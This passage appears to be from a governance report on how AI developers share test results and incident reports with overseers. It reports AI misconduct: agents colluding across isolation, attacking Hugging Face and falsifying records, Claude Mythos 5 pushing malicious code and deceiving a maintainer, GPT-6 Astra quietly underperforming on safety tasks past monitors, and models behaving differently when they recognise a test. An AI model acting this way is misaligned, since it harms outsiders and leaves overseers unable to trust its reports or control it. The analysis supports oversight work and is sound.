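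The difference mattered because Anthropic's policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI that accelerates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that to Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, it looked as if the company had crossed the threshold, based on her reading of her colleagues' findings and Anthropic's policy.

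Anthropic had its own model, Claude, review the misalignment section of the August report and published the result. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Claude's assessment that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". According to the review, Anthropic had also redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, and could have published an abstract version instead. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but released the report without fully addressing them. Claude is not an independent reviewer of Anthropic's work, but readers could use its comments to look for gaps in the report.

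### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's review of the August report was part of a larger investigation. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

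METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. One source of evidence was a combined score from many benchmarks, which had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but was much less certain of this.

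Some of this would have been hard to detect from public releases. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could fit a different explanation, in which progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. He says that adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that explanation untenable. An overseer who learns about models only when they launch could therefore misjudge how soon the next one will arrive.

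The investigation also produced informal poll results in which Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Faster coding does not shorten a training run that still takes weeks, and many quick experiments may produce nothing useful. A developer that reported only the poll would greatly overstate the overall speedup.

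Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it withheld these details because they were confidential and could help competitors speed up their own work.

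Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, defended this decision. He acknowledged the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to move faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

This reason is plausible, because publishing a method that speeds up AI research could worsen the risk METR was studying. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider cannot tell which passages were dangerous rather than just commercially valuable. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

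METR's contract reduced the problem somewhat by allowing it to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that relevant evidence exists, which removes the uncertainty Dye described.

An earlier agreement gave Anthropic more control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have redacted any part of their October review or vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But if it had used its veto, the public might never have known that a review existed, so favourable reviews are weak evidence when the company can block unfavourable ones.

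Even METR's access in the autumn did not guarantee complete information. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to test the unreleased models itself. It relied on records and on interviews with employees, who disagreed about how much of the acceleration AI had caused.

A public authority could read the redacted evidence without giving it to competitors. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for it. Lawmakers would then see what METR saw, though they would need technical staff to interpret it and would have to keep it confidential.

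## What pre-release tests show and what they miss

Even a complete report delivered on time can mislead an overseer if the tests behind it were short, easy or badly set up. For example, two organisations tested the hacking ability of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026 and got different results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that tests models for developers, reports that the model made no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that the model broke into a well-secured simulated network in every run it completed. Both results may well be right, since the testers used different targets, but a board that saw only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

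### Testing time

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's staff had about a week for the main safety tests before GPT-4o launched that May. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days with OpenAI's newer models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

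Practice since then has varied. METR had three weeks with GPT-5. The American order of June 2026 allows the government up to 30 days with a model but sets no minimum. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) gives the launch date as 3 September 2026.

Computers can run many tests at once, so extra days mostly help with the human work of designing tests, repairing faulty ones and reading what the model did. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe investigating an incident at OpenAI for METR. They had planned one two-day visit, but returned once to settle questions about how OpenAI had put the data together and again because the data had gaps. They learned only on the third visit that a word they had taken for a stage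 of the AI agents' project was an agent's name. If they had stopped after two days, they would have reported that mistake as a finding.

### Computing, versions and the number of attempts

Testers usually limit the number of tokens (fragments of text) a model may process in each attempt. When the AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks, it set the limit at 100 million tokens. The model's results were still improving at that point, and the institute expected further gains with a higher limit. A failed test therefore shows only that the model did not succeed within the limit, and a well-funded attacker might get further.

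The version tested also matters. After its pre-release tests of Mythos Preview, the AI Security Institute received a newer version, which became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the newer version completed the 32-step company network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. Ten attempts are too few to measure that difference precisely. If nine successes fell at random among two sets of ten attempts, the sets would differ by three or more about 37% of the time. The other network, which simulates an industrial control system, provides better evidence of a real improvement, because no earlier model had completed it and the newer version did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

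Small samples are a bigger problem when testers are looking for rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1% of runs. Testers who run it 43 times have a 65% chance of never seeing the behaviour, and they need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the true rate is one in 10,000, 300 runs would have only a 3% chance of revealing it. But a developer that starts 30,000 agents for its own research would probably see it at least once, so internal use can expose a problem that the developer's tests were too small to find.

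### Access and the choice of test

An outsider who can use only the public version of a model mainly measures its safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests designed to bypass those safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures do not show what the model could do for someone whose request got through.

The remaining 8.5% also matters, because attackers can try again. With ten independent attempts, an attacker would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to users it considers risky, so the true chance could be very different. A director who reads "91.5%" should ask how many tries each tester had.

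How far apart two models appear depends on how hard the test is. On Irregular's short network-attack tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%. On avoiding detection, they scored 52% and 51%. Astra looks only slightly more capable from these scores alone, but on UK AISI's hardest network it succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. A test that both models nearly always pass can no longer measure progress, though Irregular did find a sharp increase in ability on its harder scenarios.

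Irregular's result also shows how the wording of a safety framework affects a decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, one way for a model to reach the "Critical" level is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. Irregular's tests did not show Astra doing this, but OpenAI had announced before the launch that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it later confirmed that rating. If OpenAI had waited for every tester to demonstrate the ability, it might have launched Astra under weaker safeguards.

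### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave better, or appear less capable, when it detects a test. For example, a model might misbehave in 20% of real situations but never when it detects a test. If it detects three-quarters of tests, testers will measure a rate of 5%. Another model that misbehaves 5% of the time in both tests and real use would get the same score, although it would misbehave only a quarter as often in real use.

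The AI Security Institute tested whether Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 would sabotage safety research. Neither model attempted sabotage on its own initiative. The institute called this its most encouraging finding but could not rule out that the models had detected the test and behaved differently because of it.

Models can also use the belief that they are in a test as an excuse. In an incident described below, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people during a UK AISI test in July 2026. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without valid justification, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in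 AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that telling the model in replays that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate.

Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A board should therefore not dismiss a bad result just because the model thought it was being tested. Good behaviour from a model that has recognised a test is weaker evidence, since recognising the test may be why it behaved well.

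Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also mentioned more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. An overseer who received only the attack rates would not know about this disagreement.

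Making tests safer can make this problem worse, because a simulated world protects bystanders but may give a model more clues that it is in a test. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI tested it in a world simulated entirely by other AI models, so nothing it did could affect anyone. The model carried out unauthorised attack activity in 29.2% of simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*), a higher rate than two earlier OpenAI models (UK AISI, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*). Because the simulation may have contained such clues, the comparison between models is probably more reliable than the 29.2% figure, which should not be read as a forecast for ordinary use.

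A model can also hold back without anyone noticing. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on some of OpenAI's safety research tasks and that the company's monitors mostly missed it.

### How to read the Zero Energy result

Zero Energy is UK AISI's hardest simulated company network. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it had the network's security design reviewed and did not deliberately leave a way in. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI announced that both Astra models had taken over the network without human help in every completed run. In April, the best model had only just managed to complete a small, weakly defended network.

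A director who read only that headline might conclude that the models could break into almost any company, or might dismiss the test as artificial. The following details would help prevent both mistakes.

| Detail | Zero Energy | Why a board needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Switched off | The result measures the models' ability, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do |
| Defenders | None were active | Nobody tried to detect or stop the attack, so a comparable real network would probably be harder to take over |
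| Starting access | A set-up error gave the models more than UK AISI intended | The models may have skipped a difficult step; the board should ask for a corrected test |
| Earlier model | GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time | This suggests a large gain in ability, provided that Sol had the same starting access |
| Number of runs | Success in every completed run | The board needs the number started as well, and the reasons that any run did not finish |
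| Cost | A median of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra | An attacker could afford to try many times |
| Date | Published 89 days after the release of GPT-6 Astra | The announcement came too late for that model's first release decision |

The number of runs affects how confident the board can be. Five successes in five runs would be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 55%. Ten successes in ten runs would raise that minimum to 74%. If testers started ten runs and only six finished, success in "every completed run" could mean a success rate anywhere from 60% to 100%, depending on why the other four stopped.

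The set-up error is a more serious weakness than the deliberate lack of safeguards, because it could have made the network easier to take over than UK AISI intended. But the models still had to find a route through the network, and nobody had planted one. UK AISI concluded that the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. That conclusion seems reasonable because OpenAI had other evidence too.

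The board should also use results from tests without safeguards for some of its decisions. Anyone who stole the model's weights could remove its safeguards, and some employees already work with versions that lack the usual filters. The board needs evidence on how well the safeguards hold when it decides on public release, but for decisions about internal use and protection against theft, it should assume that an attacker or a faulty agent could use most of the ability UK AISI measured.

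### The July 2026 incidents

Tests of a model's dangerous capabilities can themselves be dangerous, as OpenAI's were in July 2026. From 8 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises, using several models, including one it had not released. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how OpenAI would score their work. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible.

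The agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone. A test of a single agent would have missed this, so a board should also learn how many copies of a model the testers ran together and whether those copies could communicate.

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, ten days after the attack began, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. METR's investigators arrived on 29 July and published their findings on 26 August. They praised OpenAI for inviting them early and answering their questions, but OpenAI could redact non-public information and set the scope of their work, which did not cover a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Agents had falsified records, though only on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, so even complete logs may be partly inaccurate.

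Anthropic's incidents took longer to find. The company paused all its hacking tests on 23 July, according to Forkast, and a week later disclosed that its models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while preparing material for METR, Anthropic discovered that the search had missed some transcripts. Those transcripts contained a fourth case, in which a pre-release version of Opus 4.6 had gained access to an outsider's systems in January 2026.

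Anthropic discovered that incident months after releasing Opus 4.6, so nobody who approved the release could have taken it into account. The affected organisation presumably didn't learn the cause until Anthropic notified it. This problem differs from concealment, because Anthropic could not have reported an incident it had not noticed.

In all four cases, the tests came from the same outside partner, and the developer's model had been told it had no internet access when it did. An independent evaluator can therefore make mistakes that harm outsiders, so the setup of its tests still needs to be checked. Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate for eight weeks with access to transcripts and staff.

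The third set of incidents happened at UK AISI, whose *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to insert harmful code into a public software project and to deceive the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

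UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. The problem began on 25 July, but the institute noticed it only on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour. They briefed the National Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The institute also contacted other people affected, and it warned GitHub, the platform involved, before publishing its account on 4 August.

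UK AISI reported quickly, but it could have acted on an earlier warning, since its runs with open internet access began four days after OpenAI's disclosure. The institute later acknowledged that it had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved. It now requires staff to justify such access and is introducing monitoring that can stop a running test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), open access is no longer standard in the institute's hacking tests.

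Set-up errors contributed to all these incidents and to the Zero Energy result. Some errors made tasks impossible, which can lower a model's score and encourage it to look for forbidden workarounds. Others gave a model more access than the testers intended. A list of known errors would take up little space in a report and would often help a board more than a more precise score.

### Should reporting start at internal deployment?

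The incidents weaken the case for waiting until public release to inform overseers. The unreleased OpenAI model and the early version of Opus 4.6 both affected outsiders before any customer could use them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that developers can no longer guarantee their agents will stay inside test environments. UK AISI also warned in its incident report that capable agents may cause harm when they exceed their authority in an internal research setting.

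A developer may also decide never to release a model. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the companies could fix the problems, while others wanted training to stop. These are insiders' accounts rather than test results, and the most worried employees may be the most likely to talk to a journalist.

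Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. A company that did so would never have to file a report due at public release, even though the model might be doing much of the company's research. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. California's summaries of internal risk would still cover such a model, but the developer can send them months after internal use begins.

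Developers already produce some of the evidence that an earlier report would need. OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation, a check on whether it behaves as intended, before staff can use it. The company could send the result to a board committee on the day it decides on staff access, with a note on who will have access and how it will monitor the model. This would take very little work compared with running the test.

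A fair objection to earlier reporting is that it could produce many false warnings, because developers create many experimental versions, most of which never leave a small research team. Suppose a company makes 50 versions a year, two of them dangerous, and uses a test that catches 90% of dangerous versions but wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. On average, the test would produce 1.8 correct warnings and 4.8 false ones a year, so nearly three-quarters of the warnings would be false. An overseer who received them all might stop reading them carefully.

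Anthropic's larger search shows how many false alarms real monitoring can produce. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Sending every flag to a regulator would have been useless, and even Anthropic's own staff needed an AI model to sort them.

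Early reports can also become outdated quickly, because developers keep training a model after its first internal use. A company that must report every worrying result may also decide to look less hard, a problem Polinsky and Shavell described for product tests. METR's investigators had a related worry that harsh public criticism might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. This influenced some of their wording, but they stood by their conclusions.

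A narrower rule would avoid much of the burden. Suppose the company in the example above reported only on versions that were substantially more capable than anything it already used, and that this left six versions, including both dangerous ones. The same test would then produce 1.8 correct warnings and 0.4 false ones, so fewer than one in five warnings would be false. However, the company would first have to recognise which versions were substantially more capable. OpenAI underestimated the model that attacked Hugging Face, so a rule based only on measured capability could have missed it. The company should therefore also report when it gives a model wider access to its systems, allows it to work without supervision or greatly increases the number of agents, even if the model's test scores have barely changed.

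Earlier reporting might not have prevented the July incidents. OpenAI would probably have repeated its underestimate in any report, and UK AISI's specialists did not foresee what Mythos 5 would do. Still, a report at public launch would have come too late to help Hugging Face, while one at the start of internal use would at least have given someone outside the team a chance to ask how OpenAI was monitoring its agents.

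## What experts think should be reported

Researchers broadly agree that a developer should assess a powerful model's risks before releasing it, but they agree much less about whom the developer should tell. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to take an online survey, and 51 completed it between 26 April and 8 May.

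The survey contained 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. These are companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Respondents rated each statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or answered "I don't know". Twenty statements were optional, so fewer people answered them.

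| What labs should do | Agree | Strongly agree | Disagree | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 98% | 92% | 0% | 51 |
| Commission an outside audit of the model before deployment | 98% | 84% | 2% | 51 |
| Report accidents and near misses to governments and other labs | 96% | 76% | 2% | 51 |
| Treat significant updates like new models, including a new risk assessment | 80% | 45% | 14% | 51 |
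| Treat internal deployment like public deployment | 78% | 28% | 8% | 36 |
| Notify a government before deployment | 73% | 25% | 10% | 51 |
| Let other labs' researchers examine a model before deployment | 59% | 18% | 15% | 39 |
| Notify people the model will harm before deployment | 56% | 22% | 6% | 36 |
| Notify other labs before deployment | 42% | 11% | 13% | 38 |

Nearly all the experts surveyed wanted a risk assessment and an outside audit, and most strongly supported both. Most also wanted developers to notify a government, but only a quarter agreed strongly. Notifying other labs had the least support of the 50 practices in the survey, mainly because many were undecided. Of the 38 who answered, 16 agreed, 5 disagreed and 17 were neutral or did not know.

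The experts were much more willing to have labs tell competitors about past safety problems than about upcoming launches. Almost all supported reporting accidents and near misses to other labs, and 92% of those who answered wanted labs to share information about security threats and incidents. They may have had doubts about advance notice of a launch because it would help a competitor time its own, but this is a guess, since Schuett and colleagues did not ask for reasons.

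### Who answered the survey

Of the 51 respondents, 25 worked for AGI labs. Across all 50 statements, they agreed more than respondents from academia and civil society. But they were less supportive of notifying governments, averaging 0.5 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.5 for academics and 1.0 for civil society. This is what one would expect from people whose employers would have to send the notices, but the groups were small and the difference was not statistically significant.

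The lab respondents may not represent the industry evenly. Of the 33 people who let Schuett and colleagues publish their names, 11 gave Google DeepMind as their affiliation, one gave Anthropic and none gave OpenAI. Another 18 stayed anonymous, so the mix of affiliations across all respondents could be different.

Schuett and colleagues invited 92 people with a record of work on AGI safety and governance, and acknowledged that they had probably favoured experts they already knew. People who make a career of AI safety are likely to support safety measures, and the 41 who ignored the invitation may have been less enthusiastic about them. If all 41 opposed both measures, support among the 92 would still be 54% for risk assessments before deployment, but would fall to 40% for notifying governments.

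The survey is also more than three years old and predates California's SB 53, the European code of practice and the incidents of July 2026, any of which could have changed people's minds. It did not identify company directors as a group, so it cannot show what boards want to receive.

Some later researchers have consulted experts to design particular reporting schemes, which are more specific than the survey's statements.

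### Reporting a test so that others can judge it

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for describing tests of chemical and biological capabilities in system cards. They revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

- the danger that the test is meant to detect
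- how the testers built and scored it
- which version of the model they tested, with which safeguards, and how they drew out its abilities
- the results, including the number of runs and the uncertainty
- how well people did on the same test, or another comparison
- what the developer concluded from the results

A system card gets one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for partly meeting it. Not every criterion applies to every test, since some cover human graders and others cover automated ones.

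The developer should state which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether it decided this before running the test. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' example answers, a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test is strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level ability. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has that ability, so more tests are needed. An overseer who received only a score of 65% might draw a much firmer conclusion than the test could support.

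Under two other criteria, the developer should state how long its staff had to interpret the results before deployment and describe any notable disagreements about what the results meant. A board would have good reason to ask for a delay if it learned that staff had two days for this, or that two of the developer's biologists disputed the conclusion.

Developers may leave hazardous details out of the public document. To get credit for those details, they must give them to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the system card. This resembles the tiered access that California's policy report recommended, but it also gives the public some evidence that an outsider has read the omitted details.

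STREAM measures only how well a developer describes its tests. A badly designed test could earn full marks if the description made its flaws visible. The criteria also apply mainly to the tests a developer reports, so a developer could probably leave out a whole test without losing points. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three system cards from spring 2025 with STREAM and notes that several developers already share many details with particular outside organisations. A government institute may therefore have received more information than a low score suggests.

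### Who would receive which details

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, divide a developer's information into three categories. Development and deployment information covers current and upcoming training runs, including computing power, data and training methods, and how people use the model. Only governments would receive it. Governments, other participating developers and independent experts would all receive the other two categories:

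- Risks and harms, which include test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, accidents and near misses.
- Mitigations, which include safeguards, security standards and internal review procedures, as well as occasions when those procedures failed.

Kolt and colleagues propose that developers receive information from competitors only if they contribute their own. They would also remove the developer's name from potentially embarrassing reports before competitors or outside experts saw them, but trusted government bodies would still receive the name. They acknowledge that the tests described in a report may reveal who wrote it. The United States has about five frontier companies, so one that received an anonymous report from another would have only about four candidates to consider.

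The categories also overlap. A new way to make a model follow instructions is a safeguard, which competitors would hear about, but it may also make the model more useful, which would make it a commercial secret. Kolt and colleagues give detailed examples for cybersecurity and biology but do not draw a precise line. They also leave open when developers should report, which could be a fixed number of days before or after deployment, or when a model reaches a certain level of capability or risk.

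A 2026 scheme by Charnock and colleagues focuses on models that developers use internally. Developers would explain how each model is related to their public ones, how it scores on tests of AI research, and what share of the company's internal computing for running models it uses. They would also report which uses they prohibit and roughly how many employees have access. They would publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders, under a confidentiality agreement where necessary.

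Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report the test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Reporting after updates is essential because, on a 90-day schedule alone, developers could have reported nothing during the 42 days that Claude Mythos Preview was used internally before its release to partners.

They also give an example of what outsiders can find with access. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A written description of those systems from Anthropic would probably not have revealed these weaknesses, because Anthropic did not know about them.

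### Reporting early warnings

In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) want governments to hear about dangerous capabilities before they are fully developed. They break each dangerous capability into "precursory capabilities", the simpler abilities a model must have first. A burglar, for example, must know how to use lock-picking tools before opening a vault.

Their main example is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The earliest steps toward scheming are being able to achieve goals and to reason about itself. Later steps include reasoning that it should evade oversight, lying about its abilities, and finally cheating on safety tests undetected. A developer would report each step when its tests first detected it, before deployment. Today's AI agents have clearly passed the earliest steps, so the useful warnings would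 come from the later ones.

The reports would go to a government AI safety institute. As a model got closer to the final danger, the institute would protect the information more strictly, if necessary by classifying it and dealing only with company staff who had security clearance. It would also alert institutes in other countries that could keep the information equally secure. If the full report was too sensitive to share, it could send a version without the secret details.

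Pistillo and Stix prefer safety institutes partly because most have no regulatory powers, so companies may speak to them more freely. For the European AI Office, which does have such powers, they suggest separating the staff who receive these reports from those who enforce the law. That could encourage companies to be candid, but it might also keep a warning from the officials who could restrict the model. The American institute's priorities do not include loss of control, which the scheming example is meant to detect.

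In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) propose a scheme for reporting dangerous AI capabilities, based on how computer-security researchers report software flaws. They interviewed 66 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and other organisations while designing it. Anyone who found a dangerous capability, including a developer, an evaluator or an independent researcher, would report it to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would check the report and pass it to "defenders", the agencies and companies that could respond to the danger.

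In one hypothetical case, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure. A coordinator alerts the federal cybersecurity agency, which confirms the result. Agencies then use the model to find and repair weaknesses before a hostile country builds a similar one. Reporting the capability only at public launch would leave much less time for repairs.

Each report would give a full account of the dangerous-capability tests run during training and before deployment, including their results. It would also describe the safeguards and the computing power used. O'Brien and colleagues propose penalties for developers that fail to report or report inaccurately. Penalties would address missing tests more directly than STREAM does, but the government would still need a way to discover that tests were missing.

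| Scheme | What developers report | When | Who receives it | What stays confidential | Do competitors find out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolt and colleagues | Training plans, uses, risks, incidents and safeguards | Left open | Governments, participating developers and independent experts | Development details go only to governments; some reports omit the developer's name | Yes, about risks and safeguards, if they also contribute |
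| Pistillo and Stix | Early signs of dangerous capabilities | When tests first detect them, before deployment | Government safety institutes | Protection increases as the danger gets closer | No |
| O'Brien and colleagues | All dangerous-capability tests, safeguards and computing power | When someone finds a dangerous capability, ideally before deployment | A government coordinator, then selected defenders | Only those who need to respond are told before the public | Yes, when they can help with the response |
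| McCaslin and colleagues | Methods and results of chemical and biological tests | When the developer publishes a system card | The public | Hazardous details go to an independent body | Yes, from the public document |
| Charnock and colleagues | Capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of internal models | Test scores after a major update, or at least every 90 days | Regulators, trusted outsiders and the public | The public gets summaries | Only from the public summaries |

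### Should competitors be told?

All five schemes would give sensitive details to some trusted body and less to the public. They differ most on how much to tell competitors. O'Brien and colleagues include other AI companies among the defenders because they can check whether their own models have the same dangerous ability. If one developer finds that its model can get around a common type of safeguard, its competitors' customers may be at risk too.

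Pistillo and Stix worry that news of a breakthrough would make competitors hurry and neglect safety. Even a report that omits the method can reveal that something is possible. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's evidence about how AI was speeding up its research. O'Brien and colleagues say companies also fear that sharing test results with one another could break competition law.

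The survey results suggest a reasonable compromise. Developers could tell competitors about incidents and weaknesses that they need to fix, and tell only governments about new capabilities and launch dates. A government could then warn a competitor whose model probably had the same capability. This would work only if the government could recognise such cases quickly, which would require technical staff and regular contact with every developer.

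### Whether agreement survives deadlines and costs

Schuett and colleagues suspected that wording their statements abstractly increased agreement. They did not specify when a developer should notify a government, what the notice should contain or whether the government could delay a release. Some experts could have imagined a one-page notice on launch day and others a full report 90 days earlier, yet all could have agreed that developers should notify governments.

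Some of the survey's results suggest that support for a measure falls as it requires more work from labs. Almost everyone wanted a risk assessment before deployment, but about a fifth did not agree that labs should treat significant updates like new models. While 98% supported safety restrictions in general, 76% agreed that labs should strongly consider offering powerful models only through an interface they control.

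The dispute over whether the June 2026 executive order should give the government 90, 30 or 14 days with a model shows how much a deadline matters. All three periods fit the principle that developers should show their models to the government before release.

Most of the schemes avoid this dispute. O'Brien and colleagues want Congress to set deadlines. They cite an American law that requires certain cyber incidents to be reported within 72 hours, but they do not propose a figure for AI. Only Charnock and colleagues specify a number of days, and only for test scores.

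The costs are a little clearer. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that a coordinator with 15 staff would need about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. That seems small compared with the harm that one good warning could prevent. The estimate excludes the work of developers and of the agencies that would have to respond. McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit the work for developers by asking mainly for information that a rigorous test already produces, and they found that a few sentences would satisfy many of their criteria.

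For companies, the larger risks of reporting may be lawsuits, damaged reputations and lost secrets. At a workshop that Schuett and colleagues held during the survey, participants named legal liability and competition between labs among the main obstacles to common safety practices. Kolt and colleagues propose legal protection for companies that report. They also suggest that developers in a voluntary scheme pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. The deposit would have to be very large to influence a frontier developer, and legal protection could go too far if it also covered negligence that a report revealed.

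The schemes are also less independent than they look. Markus Anderljung and Lennart Heim worked on both the 2023 survey and Kolt and colleagues' proposal. Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind answered the survey and co-wrote the proposal, and Kolt worked on it there too. Pistillo and Stix work for Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, and some of the people behind STREAM work for METR and SecureBio, which also evaluate AI. These people know the subject well, but their agreement is weak evidence that company directors, finance chiefs or regulators with small budgets would accept the same terms.
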